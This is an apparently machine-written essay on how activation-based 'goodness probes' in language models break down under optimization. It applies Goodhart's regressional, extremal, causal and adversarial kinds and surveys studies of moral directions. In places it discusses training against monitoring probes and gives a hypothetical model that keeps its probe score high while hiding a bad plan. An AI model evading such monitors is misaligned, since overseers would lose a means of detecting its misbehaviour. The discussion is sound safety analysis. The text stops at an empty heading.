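# How a goodness probe fails under optimization: telling regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart effects apart

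## What a goodness probe is and what it means to optimize against it

A goodness probe is a small classifier attached to a language model. It turns the model's activations, the numbers computed internally while the model processes a text, into a single score meant to show how good an act, a text or an outcome is according to the model. Researchers already build probes for narrower properties such as toxicity, factual error and harmful intent. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind probes that screen requests to Google's Gemini models for misuse. Probes need little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations.

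Goodness is a harder target than any of these because people disagree about it and no outside test settles the disagreement. A probe that does well on ordinary examples may also do badly once somebody uses its score to choose, train or alter things, since doing so raises the score but may not raise goodness.

### Activations, directions and probes

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the model produces a list of numbers called activations. Most probes use activations from the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its contribution. In Pythia-12B, an open model, this list has 5,120 numbers, so we can treat it as a point in a space of 5,120 dimensions.

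A direction is a vector in that space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, as *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) sets it out, models represent many abstract concepts, sentiment and harmfulness among them, as approximately linear directions. The further an activation lies along the direction, the more of the concept is present, and negative values indicate the opposite. The hypothesis allows a concept to need several directions, but a linear probe uses only one:

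score = w·h + b

Here h is the activation, w is the direction, and b is a constant that moves the zero point. The product w·h is found by multiplying the matching entries of w and h and adding up the results. Many researchers then convert the score to a probability with a logistic function, as *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) does for a probe of whether an answer is correct.

Suppose a model had only two numbers in each activation, and fitting gave w = (0.8, 0.6) and b = −1. The activation (3, 1) scores 0.8×3 + 0.6×1 − 1 = 2, and (0, 1) scores −0.4, so the probe classifies the first as good and the second as not good. The activation (0, 5) also scores 2, although it is five units away from (3, 1), because moving at a right angle to w doesn't change the score. Pythia-12B would have 5,119 independent directions at right angles to w. The score also has no upper limit, so (30, 10)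 scores 29 even if the examples used for fitting included nothing like it.

The values of w and b come from labelled examples. Wehner and Fritz (2025) describe a typical method in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*. They had a small model, Gemma-3-1B, respond to toxic internet comments, averaged the activations over the words of each response, and used a separate text classifier to label the response toxic or not. They then fitted a logistic regression to 500 of these examples at layer 20, which separated the two groups best of the model's 34 layers. A goodness probe is fitted the same way, with labels for good and bad. Fitting makes the probe agree with the labels as closely as it can, but the labels may not match the model's own concept of goodness, or goodness itself.

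The classifier learns to separate a concept's presence from its absence, but researchers then interpret its output as how strongly the model represents the concept, a practice that *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes as standard. This interpretation adds an assumption, because even if a probe can tell good acts from bad ones, a score of 29 may not mark something better than a score of 2. Small design choices also affect a probe's accuracy. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a probe on the last token of an answer reached a macro-F1 of 0.834 (an accuracy measure on which 1.0 is perfect), while a probe on the average over all tokens, fitted to the same 1,000 questions, reached 0.761.

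### Why aim an AI at its own concept of goodness

Nobody has written a definition of goodness precise enough to program into a machine. But a system that has learned from a lot of human language needs some concept of goodness to understand what people mean, and we could make that concept the system's goal instead of writing a definition. Steven Byrnes (2023) worked out a version of this idea in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*. His plan is for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that learns roughly as a brain does, with one part that forms thoughts and another that assigns each thought a value.

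Byrnes starts with a person whose hero announces that the moon is wonderful. The person comes to love the moon, and soon also moon-themed trading cards and trips to the moon, because those thoughts have the moon as a component. Under the plan, developers do the same thing by hand. They find the neural activity that goes with "human flourishing" inside the AGI and set its value extremely high, perhaps with everything else at zero. The AGI then favours plans that strongly activate the concept. In a later post, *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), Byrnes proposes a toy model in which desires are a "learned linear functional on beliefs", meaning a weighted sum that turns a thought into a number, which is the w·h of a linear probe.

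Byrnes thinks such an AGI would not fool itself into believing that humans flourish, because it would judge the plan of fooling itself by its present values, just as someone who loves the moon would not settle for a paper circle taped to the ceiling. Byrnes is less confident about other problems. If developers locate the concept by recording what is active when a character in a video says "human flourishing", they may have found the concept of a person saying those words. Byrnes would check by studying when the neurons fire and what they connect to. Even the right concept is a loose bundle of associations, which may separate as the AGI learns more or considers unfamiliar plans. For that case, the plan is to "just hope for the best". *My AGI safety research* (2025) still lists the overall approach as one of two "sketchy plans" for alignment.

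Byrnes thinks that applying the plan to language models by straightforwardly training them on interpretability signals is almost definitely a very bad idea. In his account, the brain keeps beliefs and desires in different places and they learn in different ways, so a reward computed from a belief does not directly rewrite the belief. Language models have no such division. A goodness probe on a language model still resembles the plan, and researchers can test it now. It also raises the same worries about finding the right concept and about what happens to that concept in unfamiliar situations.

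### Five ways to push on a probe

Optimization pressure is how hard somebody selects or changes things to raise the probe's score. The five forms below run roughly from weakest to strongest, based on how directly each acts on w·h + b, but a long search over inputs can move a score further than a short training run.

**Choosing among outputs.** In best-of-n selection, one draws n outputs from the model and keeps the one with the highest score. The model's weights don't change, and every candidate is something it would have written anyway. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 256 is on average about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) had Gemma-3-12B-IT write up to 256 attempts at repairing each factual error in its answers, settled by majority vote whether to retract or correct the claim, and let a probe pick the best attempt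 of that type. Success kept rising with n, and at 256 it was nearly 15 percentage points higher than what the same model achieved by grading its attempts in words. The probes in that study are more elaborate than w·h + b, and they concern facts, which a grader with web search can check, whereas there is no comparable check for goodness.

**Searching for inputs.** This kind of search changes the prompt while the model's weights stay fixed. The usual method starts with a string of tokens, uses gradients to guess which swaps would raise the score, tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, ran such a search on Pythia-12B for 50 random directions at each of seven layers. It found higher scores than 1,024 random prompts did, and higher than the best passages in 100 million tokens of ordinary text. They illustrate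 the gain over random sampling with a score 7.5 standard deviations above the mean, which would occur about once in 31 trillion draws from a normal distribution. Much of the gain came from gibberish, however. When they allowed only reasonably fluent prompts, the search did slightly worse than scanning ordinary text. A newer method, described by Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) in *ADAPT*, starts from several independent groups of prompts and beat the older search on 78.6% of 486 directions in Gemma 2 2B.

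**Using the score as a reward.** In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the probe scores them, and training changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Training receives only a number for each finished text, so the weights get no direct information about w. Prasad and colleagues trained a model this way for 360 steps and computed the score on a frozen copy of the original model. Changes to the trained model's own activations had no effect on the copy's, so it could raise its score only by writing different text. It hallucinated 10% less than the original. (Their headline figure of 58% also counts corrections inserted into the text and best-of-32 selection.) The method is attractive partly because it is cheap. Rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for a large model with web search as the judge.

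Wehner and Fritz tried a related method that uses the probe only to rank responses. They sampled five responses to each prompt, took the one with the lowest toxicity score as the preferred example and the one with the highest as the rejected example, and trained the model on these pairs.

Many safety researchers object to all such training because it undermines a tool that developers need for noticing misbehaviour. Critics call it "the Most Forbidden Technique", and they repeated the objection in July 2026 when Goodfire, the company behind *Features as Rewards*, reproduced the method on its training platform. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026) responds that the real problem is training on every reliable monitoring method developers have, which leaves none in reserve.

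**Passing gradients through the probe.** The weights may change here too, but now the gradient gives the direction in which to change each one. The gradient of w·h + b with respect to h is w, so training pushes the activations along the probe's direction, whether or not the text improves. In their second experiment, Wehner and Fritz held the probe fixed and added its toxicity probability to the ordinary training loss. Training on toxic comments raised the share of toxic responses from 0.22 to 0.38 without the extra term and to 0.35 with it, a small difference from a single run. A goodness probe's score would instead be subtracted from the loss, so that training rewards a higher score.

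**Writing the direction into the activations.** Steering replaces h with h + αw while the model runs, where α sets the strength. This changes the activations but not the prompt or the weights (*Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, 2026). In the two-dimensional example, w has length one, so adding 10w raises every score by exactly 10. That increase follows from the arithmetic and is not evidence of goodness. Any evidence has to come from how the later layers respond to the altered activation, which depends heavily on α. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that weak steering fails to change behaviour meaningfully and overly strong steering can degrade performance.

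### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people put pressure on it "for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy under optimization. For a goodness probe, the proxy is the score.

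Scott Garrabrant argued earlier, in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, that Goodhart's law covers at least four mechanisms. His running example is basketball, where a scout who wants good players might choose them by height.

- Regressional: selecting on the proxy also selects for the gap between proxy and goal, so a random seven-footer will probably play worse than the best player, who in Garrabrant's example is 6′3″.
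- Extremal: at extreme values the proxy may lose the relationship it had in the ordinary range, as with Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, who needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: raising the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal leaves the goal where it was, as when the scout issues thick-soled shoes.
- Adversarial: optimizing a proxy gives others with different goals a reason to make it look high, and so aspiring players lie about their height.

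The shoes example replaces Garrabrant's own example of causal Goodhart, which runs in the opposite direction. In his, someone who wants to be taller notices that tall people are good at basketball and starts playing it. Garrabrant points out that causal Goodhart disappears when you only choose among existing options. It can therefore affect steering but not best-of-n selection.

### Why optimization is a stress test

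Researchers usually report a probe's quality as its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. AUROC measures average performance, so rare errors hardly affect it. Suppose one text in 10,000 is bad but scores higher than any good text. A random test set of 1,000 texts has about a 10% chance of containing such a text, and one would barely change the AUROC. But someone who scores 100,000 candidates and keeps the top one will almost certainly end up with a bad text, because the candidates will include about ten of these.

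A random test set also has the coincidental correlations of its source. If nearly every good act in the fitting data is described in warm, polite prose, a probe for polite prose will do almost as well on fresh examples from that source as a probe for goodness would. Cardoso and colleagues give this as a reason for constructing inputs, because a search can separate features that happen to occur together in a dataset, such as a topic and the language of the text. Thompson and colleagues used a search to study a neuron in Pythia-12B that responds to phrases like "for example" and "i.e.", and found that it also responds strongly to the misspelling "exmaple" and to odd combinations such as "example f.ie.". A scan of ordinary text would be very unlikely to turn up some of these inputs.

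The test can make a probe look worse or better than it is. Thompson and colleagues warn that the highest-scoring inputs may not represent how a direction normally behaves, so a bizarre top-scoring input does not show that the probe is useless on everyday text. Searches also get stuck, and over 60 runs on that same neuron from different random starting prompts, the highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. A single search that finds nothing wrong is therefore weak evidence that a probe is sound.

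## Two errors in a chain: from probe to concept, and from concept to goodness

When a search finds a text that scores very high but is plainly bad, there are two possible errors. The probe's score may be high even though the model's own evaluation of the text is not. Or the score may match the model's evaluation, but the model's concept of goodness is poor. Developers would respond to these errors differently, because a better probe fixes the first but would only measure a poor concept more accurately.

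Write P for the probe's score, C for the model's own evaluation, and G for how good the text is by the standard that matters. Then

P − G = (P − C) + (C − G)

P − C is the probe gap and C − G is the concept gap. The equation holds whatever C is, because C cancels out. It is useful only if we can estimate C without the probe.

### Splitting the error

P, C and G have no common scale, so they can't be subtracted directly. *Goodhart Taxonomy* uses percentiles when a proxy is only correlated with its goal, and the same method works here if we rank one set of texts on all three measures and subtract the percentiles. Suppose a reply is at the 99th percentile by probe score, the 97th by the model's evaluation and the 40th by goodness. The probe gap is 2 points and the concept gap is 57, so nearly all the error comes from the concept. If the reply were at the 45th percentile by the model's evaluation,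 the gaps would be 54 and 5, and most of the error would come from the probe. Percentiles don't show how extreme a score is, because the top text in a set gets the same rank however far it is ahead of the others.

The gaps can also cancel. For example, a model might overrate flattery while the probe is fitted to labels from people who dislike it. A flattering reply might then stand at the 50th percentile by score, the 80th by the model's evaluation and the 50th by goodness. The gaps are −30 and +30, so the total error is zero. A more faithful probe would rank the reply closer to the 80th percentile, which would help a researcher study how the model evaluates replies but wouldn't help them pick good ones.

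A probe's score P can correlate well with a concept C, and C with goodness G, while P correlates poorly with G. The post *when is correlation transitive* works out the possible range. If the first two correlations both equal a, the correlation between P and G can be anything from 2a² − 1 to 1. The minimum is 0.28 for a = 0.8 but −0.28 for a = 0.6, so higher scores could go with worse texts even though both of the other correlations are positive. The minimum is above zero only when a exceeds about 0.71. If we know nothing else about the three quantities, the best guess is the product of the two correlations, which is 0.64 for a = 0.8 and 0.36 for a = 0.6. We usually do know something else about a goodness probe, because people supplied the labels, and this connects P to G in a way that bypasses C. All these figures describe texts that nobody has optimized.

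### How each kind arises at each link

Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions require a goal, an imperfect proxy for it, and pressure on the proxy. Both links in the chain qualify, because the probe's score P is an imperfect proxy for the concept C, and C is an imperfect proxy for goodness G. Optimizing P indirectly optimizes C, to the extent that the probe tracks it. More of the pressure therefore reaches C when the probe is more accurate, so a developer who improves a probe should expect a larger share of the remaining failures to come from the difference between C and G.

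Two earlier papers also split an error along a chain. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, separate the gap between what developers want and the objective they write down from the gap between that objective and the trained model, and argue that similar Goodhart reasoning applies to both. *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* uses a longer chain, from what a designer ideally wants to what the system's behaviour reveals. It assigns one kind of Goodhart effect to each of three gaps in the chain: regressional to the choice of a formalism, extremal to the choice of a proxy within it, and causal to the software that implements the proxy.

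That assignment doesn't carry over to probes. Its authors are unsure where regressional effects end and extremal ones begin, and they think adversarial effects could arise almost anywhere. They also say all four kinds can occur when a trained model acquires its own objective. A model's concept of goodness resembles such an objective in that training produced it and nobody wrote it down.

Crossing the four kinds with the two links gives eight cases.

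| Kind | Probe link: P rises and C does not keep up | Concept link: C rises with P and G does not keep up |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The model rates 256 replies about equally. One wins because its wording happens to raise the score. | The score matches the model's evaluation exactly. The winning reply is one whose benefits the model slightly overestimates. |
| Extremal | A string of gibberish outscores all ordinary text, though the model doesn't take it to describe anything good. | Contentment usually goes with things going well. The model gives its highest evaluation to a population drugged into permanent contentment. |
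| Causal | Steering adds the probe's direction at the layer where the probe sits. The score jumps, but the model's verdict on the act stays the same. | Training on the score teaches a model to add "everyone agreed to this" to its plans. Its evaluation of them rises, though nobody asked anyone. |
| Adversarial | A model with aims of its own learns to keep its score high while it plans something that it evaluates as bad. | A company knows that the score decides which products an assistant recommends. It floods the web with essays on how good its product is for children, and models trained on them come to rate it highly. |

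The two causal cells match subtypes in Manheim and Garrabrant's paper. In "metric manipulation", the optimizer sets the proxy directly, as steering sets P. In "intermediary intervention", it changes something on the path between the goal and the proxy. The false claim of consent does this by changing C, if an act's goodness normally influences the model's evaluation (C) and that evaluation influences the score (P). Best-of-n selection leaves both causal cells empty.

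### What anyone can observe

P is easy. Anybody with access to the activations can compute it exactly, as often as they like.

C is harder to measure, since the probe was supposed to do that. Researchers can also use the model's answer when they ask whether an act is good, its choice between two options, a second probe, or the change in its behaviour when they alter its activations. Each of these has its own errors. The model's answer, for example, may reflect training in how to talk about moral questions more than it reflects the evaluation that guides its choices.

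Collecting several readouts is still useful. As *Goodhart Taxonomy* notes, if two proxies have independent errors, you can optimize one and use the other to estimate accurately how much you gained. But independent errors are hard to get. Two probes fitted to the same 500 labelled examples will tend to share more mistakes than a probe and a forced choice between two plans.

No instrument measures G. The closest substitute is considered human judgment (H), meaning what people conclude once they have the relevant facts, time to think and a chance to hear objections. H is also a proxy, so the chain has a third link, H − G, which no experiment measures. Maier and colleagues give two reasons to expect trouble with any such standard. People and cultures disagree about what ethical behaviour is, and even one person rarely has preferences consistent enough to form a utility function, a rule that gives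 every outcome a number.

In practice, researchers can estimate the difference between P and another readout of C, and between that readout and H. The accuracy of these stand-ins limits how well researchers can test for each gap.

The labels used to fit a probe are usually cruder than H. People write them quickly, or another classifier produces them, as in Wehner and Fritz's toxicity experiments. Suppose the labellers condemn white lies and the model does not. Fitting pulls P toward the labellers' view, which creates a probe gap even though the fitting worked as intended. If the labellers are right about white lies, the gap may even make P a better measure of G.

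### What a flawed concept would be

The concept gap depends on what G is, and philosophers disagree about that.

A moral realist thinks that some moral judgments are true whatever anybody believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) describes a similar position, objectivism, which includes the claim that reasonable, well-informed people can sometimes justify such judgments from the evidence they have. For a realist, the model's concept could be flawed because the model has false beliefs about goodness, or because the concept picks out a different property altogether. Philosophers illustrate the second possibility with Moral Twin Earth, an imagined planet whose inhabitants use the word "good" to guide their choices as we do, but where a different property underlies their use of it. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), a response to Timothy Williamson,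 argues that knowledge of such a twin property would be practically as bad as false moral beliefs. So a model could apply its concept correctly and still choose badly.

Under realism, the model can also be right where people are wrong. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truth is objective and an AI is a genuine moral agent, the AI will depart from its designers' list of values only where the list is mistaken. Those are large assumptions, and some differences between C and H, such as a high score for gibberish, are clearly the model's errors. But a realist can't assume that all of them are. Studying the model's activations more closely wouldn't settle who is right either. *Good on Twin Earth* (2014) points out that we let scientists tell us the true nature of natural kinds, such as water, but revise our views of what is good by doing moral theory. Realists therefore also rely on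 considered judgment, but they treat it as evidence about G, not as its definition.

If reflective endorsement is the standard, G is what people would endorse after enough information and thought, and the concept is flawed wherever they would reject its evaluations. Charlie Steiner defends a related view in *Goodhart: Endgame*, which sums up a series of posts on AIs that learn human values. Steiner denies that people have one set of true values to be found. An observer can infer several acceptable sets from the same person, and can compare them only with one another. The person's preferences about how others should model them, which Steiner calls meta-preferences, help to decide between the sets.

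In very strange situations these inferred sets disagree. Steiner thinks the whole notion of human preferences breaks down there, and that there is no wonderful hidden world to find. A realist can say that life for the drugged population in the table is much worse than the model's evaluation implies. On Steiner's view, C − G may have no definite value in some outlandish cases, and the flaw is that the model gives a very high evaluation where there is no longer any human endorsement to support it.

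Relativists hold that moral judgments are true or justified relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of a group. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, "Polygamy is morally wrong" may be true relative to one society and false relative to another. Anyone who reports a concept gap therefore has to say which group's standard they are using. Appraiser relativism uses the standard of whoever makes the judgment, which here would presumably be the people who test the probe. Agent relativism uses the standard of the people whose conduct is being judged, so G changes with the society that a text describes. On that view, a model that evaluated polygamy the same way in every society could have a flawed concept for that reason alone.

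Developers want the model to do well by some human standard, and a model that met only its own standard would still have a concept gap relative to theirs. This is so even though a relativist might treat the model as a group of one, right by its own standard. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, distinguishes the ethics that designers impose on an AI from an AI's own ethics, and would credit an AI with its own only if it could derive moral principles, intend to act on them, and revise them on reflection. Lu thinks current language models do none of these things, which is debatable but matters little for a goodness probe.

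Much of the diagnosis doesn't depend on any of this. The probe gap does not involve G, so whether a score matches the model's evaluation is a factual question about the model. Some concept gaps are uncontroversial too. If the model overrates a plan because it wrongly expects the plan to cure a disease, realists, relativists and people who favour reflective endorsement can all call the evaluation mistaken. They can say the same if the model's verdict flips when somebody rewords the description of an act without changing the act. They may still disagree about the size of the concept gap, or even its sign, on contested questions.

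### If the model has several evaluations

So far we have treated C as a single thing, but a model might instead have separate evaluations of, say, harmlessness, fairness and politeness, which agree on most texts. The question is open, since Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, found that models reach moral verdicts through a general evaluation pathway, while the kind of norm at stake can be read separately.

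Suppose a reply scores 8 out of 10 on the probe, the model gives it 8 for harmlessness and 3 for fairness, and its goodness is 3. If C is the evaluation of harmlessness, the probe gap is 0 and the concept gap is 5. If C is the evaluation of fairness, the probe gap is 5 and the concept gap is 0. The equation holds either way, so it doesn't show which choice is right. Somebody has to decide which evaluation the probe was meant to measure before attributing the error to the probe or the concept.

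One could define C by function, as whichever evaluation or mix of evaluations governs what the model does. C would then vary between tasks if the mix does. Or one could drop the single C and compute the gap between P and each evaluation separately. This reveals a failure that the original equation hides. If the score adds up harmlessness, fairness and politeness, optimization will mostly raise whichever is easiest to raise, probably politeness. The score remains an accurate sum of real evaluations but becomes a poor guide to overall goodness.

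Steiner's approach suggests comparing the evaluations with each other. Where they agree, it doesn't matter which of them is C. If optimization has made them diverge, that is a warning a researcher can see without knowing G.

### Objections to the four kinds

The taxonomy has critics. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit Manheim and Garrabrant with a useful separation of cases but say it does not fully formalise the law. A forum post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, argues that regressional Goodhart isn't Goodhart, because the law concerns a measure that stops being good or a regularity that collapses. If taller basketball players are better on average at every height, then height is no worse a guide among seven-footers than among shorter players, and a scout who uses it misses the best player simply because height is an imperfect measure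 of ability. (The correlation coefficient usually does fall when you look only at tall people, but the post's author doubts that Garrabrant meant this.) The post proposes keeping the name for failures beyond this irreducible error.

Manheim and Garrabrant had already granted part of this criticism, noting in a footnote that nobody stated Goodhart's law or its relatives formally and that their own categories do not match the original discussion. *Goodhart Taxonomy* names the adversarial kind as the main mechanism behind the original law. I think the criticism helps more than it hurts when diagnosing a probe.

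Some error appears whenever a proxy is imperfect, so its presence alone doesn't show that the probe or the concept is unusually bad. Researchers need to work out how large that error should be and then look for failures beyond it.

The post's other complaints are that the adversarial kind is very broad and that its definition refers to agents, while the others refer to statistical relationships. The mixed definitions make it hard to show that the four kinds are separate or that they cover everything. The author later accepted this mix as probably the best anyone can do, but still wanted to subdivide the adversarial category. In a comment under the post, Manheim agreed that this category was less clear than the rest and pointed to a paper that tries to improve on it. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) lists five failures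 that involve several agents: accidental steering, coordination failures, adversarial misalignment, spoofing or filtering of inputs, and the co-option of another agent's goals. According to Manheim's comment, all five are really single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, Mateusz does not treat adversarial Goodhart as a basic category. The scheme sorts failures by what the optimizer got wrong about cause and effect: which variables influence which, by what function, or with what random variation. Causal Goodhart is a mistake about which variables influence which, and extremal Goodhart is a mistake about the function. Adversarial Goodhart is just one way the world can change after the optimizer learns about it.

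Manheim and Garrabrant accept that their kinds of Goodhart effect often occur together, but say it is still useful to define them separately. With a probe, the regressional, extremal and causal kinds describe how P and C, or C and G, diverge, while the adversarial kind describes which agent causes the divergence and why. A model that hides a bad plan by producing strange activations causes a failure that is both extremal and adversarial. Refitting the probe on those activations would deal with the extremal part, but a model that still has a reason to hide the plan may find another way to do it.

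## What moral probes have been found to read

A probe can separate good acts from bad ones without reading goodness, because the two groups differ in several ways. Good acts tend to be described in warmer, more polite prose, and they usually turn out better for the people involved. When optimization produces text with some of these properties but not others, the score follows whichever property the probe's direction tracks. Several recent studies of moral directions include controls that help show which property that is.

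### What a "good" direction could track

Take the sentence "Returning the wallet was morally right." A direction might give it a high score for any of these reasons:

- The act is right (moral verdict).
- The sentence is about morality (moral subject matter). "Keeping the wallet was morally wrong" would then score about as high.
- The sentence approves of something (general evaluation), as praise for a well-built chair does.
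- Something good happens to somebody (fortune), since the owner gets the wallet back.
- The sentence contains "morally" or "right" (cue words).

The examples used for fitting decide which of these the direction can be. A common method, simpler than logistic regression, subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones. Suppose an activation is a sum of parts,

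h = v·d₁ + m·d₂ + f·d₃ + everything else

where v is the moral verdict, m is how far the text is about morality, f is fortune, and each d is a direction. With enough examples, the subtraction gives roughly

w = Δv·d₁ + Δm·d₂ + Δf·d₃

where Δ means the difference between the two averages. Whatever is equal on average in both sets cancels, and whatever differs stays in w.

Suppose the good acts average v = 1 and f = 0.8, the bad acts average v = −1 and f = −0.8, and both sets are equally about morality. Then w = 2d₁ + 1.6d₃. If the parts are at right angles and have length one, a lottery win (v = 0, f = 1) scores 1.6, while an honest confession that makes somebody lose their job (v = 1, f = −1) scores only 0.4. Matching the two sets on fortune would give w = 2d₁, so the lottery win would score 0 and the confession 2. Logistic regression weights the parts differently, but it can also use anything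 that separates the sets.

| Contrast used for fitting | What a high score may mean |
|---|---|
| Good acts against bad acts | The act is right, or things go well for somebody |
| Moral sentences against neutral ones | The text is about morality, whether it describes kindness or cruelty |
| Breaches of a moral standard against breaches of convention | The text concerns harm, say, and not manners |
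| Pleasant events against unpleasant ones | Somebody is comfortable or lucky |
| Statements the model supports against ones it opposes | The model agrees, on a question of value or of fact |

### Pleasantness, agreement and other kinds of good

In an early study, *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and Emmons (2023) found a direction for pleasantness. They put two situations into one prompt, swapped their order, and subtracted the two vectors that an OpenAI embedding model produced. They kept only the first principal component of these differences, the direction along which they vary most, and used labels only to decide which end of it meant "pleasant". This direction picked the more pleasant situation 73.7% of the time, almost as often as an older language model trained on the whole dataset (74.6%). The pairs come from the utilitarianism part of ETHICS, a benchmark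 of moral judgment, but a typical pair involves no right or wrong action and just compares a toothbrush with soft bristles to one that hurts the gums.

A direction for good news works in a similar way. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) reports that subtracting such a direction from the activations of three small models moved 70 to 84% of 50 emotionally neutral prompts towards negative feeling. Another candidate is the model's estimate of whether it is on the right track. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes a direction for this that carries over between mathematics and coding.

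Agreement is harder to separate from goodness. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to support or oppose 175 statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." The main direction of variation at layer 28 correlated 0.89 with the model's choice. It also lined up almost perfectly (0.995) with a direction for whether simple claims about alphabetical order are true. Shifting the model's activations along this direction changed how it rated the sentiment of headlines, and could make it argue for falsehoods. For example, it defended the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet by saying that "i" comes before "h". A probe fitted to a model's own yes-or-no moral judgments could therefore measure agreement more than goodness.

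A model's judgment of one kind of good can also be influenced by another. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) used sentences in which moral value varied independently of grammar or of the price of an object in the background. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated (0.05), but Qwen2.5-7B's grammar ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with people's moral ratings. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to one about paying for clean water.

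Morality influenced the grammar and price ratings, but moral ratings hardly depended on grammar or price. Flipping the activations along the moral direction raised the correlation between the same model's price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. In some closed commercial models, morality affected price ratings but not grammar ratings. These results suggest that a probe fitted on virtuous and harmful acts may be fairly free of grammar and price, while a probe fitted on "quality" in general would probably pick up moral content as well.

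### One pathway for every kind of norm

Liga and colleagues ran the most careful test of what moral components respond to. They compared three possible explanations for a component that changes a model's moral answers: it is specific to morality, it serves every judgment of what people do, whatever the norm, or it just reacts to the cue word "morally". Most earlier studies compared moral prompts with neutral ones, which cannot tell these explanations apart.

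They wrote pairs of short phrases whose better and worse versions differ in one to three tokens. Five annotators, who did not know the intended categories, rated 242 pairs, and 227 passed:

- 80 moral pairs, such as comforting or mocking a crying child at the playground.
- 107 pairs about another norm (prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or evidence), such as inspecting or forgetting the tent before a first camping trip.
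- 40 descriptive pairs about how good a thing or situation is, such as a harvest, with nobody's conduct to judge.

On a scale from 0 to 3, the annotators gave the moral pairs an average moral rating of 2.8 and the pairs about other norms 0.2. Each phrase, followed by either "is morally" or "is", was then given to 14 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. A model's answer was the total probability it gave to 14 positive next words, such as "acceptable", minus the total for 14 negative ones.

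The components were attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. For each head, the researchers ran the model on the worse version of a phrase, replaced the head's output with its output from the better version, and measured how much the answer changed. They then divided each head's effect by the total over all heads, because nearly all effects were larger on the moral prompts. Without this step, most heads would have seemed specific to morality. In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of 512 heads had significantly larger raw effects on moral pairs than on the original neutral controls. The main test used ten heads per model, chosen beforehand on 73 other moral pairs.

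These heads do not seem to respond specifically to moral content, because they carried no larger a share of the effect on moral pairs than on pairs about other norms. The ratio of the moral share to the other share was 1.00 with "morally" in the prompt (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). Nor do they seem to respond only to the cue word, since without it they still carried four to five times the share of ten random heads. Selecting new heads gave little sign of a specifically moral response either. Heads selected on half of the new moral pairs carried 1.04 times as large a share on the other half as on pairs about other norms, and heads selected on other norms carried 1.01 times as large a share on pairs about those norms as on moral pairs.

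The remaining explanation is that the heads carry general evaluation, not only judgments of conduct. They carried about a fifth more of the effect for norms than for the descriptive pairs, which might have meant that they specialise in what people do. To test this, the researchers added 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a village raffle. The heads carried the same share on these as on pairs about norms when the cue word was absent (ratio 1.00), but when it was present the share was halfway between those for norms and for things.

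The models also rely on these heads. With the cue present, removing them reduced the preference for the better version by a median of 23% on moral pairs and 28% on other norms. On 400 ETHICS scenarios that the researchers had not written, it reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37 to 39%, compared with 1 to 3% for random heads. The evidence is weaker when the model picks between two options labelled A and B. In that format, removing the heads had a larger effect than removing any random set in only six or seven of the 14 models. A forced choice may therefore depend on partly different mechanisms from a verdict in words, which matters to anyone who uses both to estimate the model's own evaluation, C.

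In a further experiment, closer to a goodness probe, the researchers averaged the difference between acceptable and unacceptable versions of the non-moral norm pairs, such as those about tents and table manners. They added this one direction to the activations at three quarters of the model's depth. Although it was computed without moral pairs, it made moral judgments more favourable in all 14 models, along with other normative and descriptive judgments. The shift was 40 to 240% of the usual gap between the better and worse versions. Directions computed separately from moral pairs and from pairs about other norms had a cosine of 0.72 to 0.94, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

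The researchers also examined sparse features, which are directions from a large learned dictionary that approximates each activation as a sum of a few entries. The features that had seemed to mark moral prompts mostly detected the cue word "morally". Descriptive phrases with no moral content, such as "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally", activated these features at 70 to 99% of the level for moral phrases. When "morally" was removed from the end of moral phrases, activation fell to between 1 and 33% of its former level. Adding "Morally speaking" at the start of the sentence had little effect, because the features respond to the word at the position where the researchers read them.

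### The small part that is specific to morality

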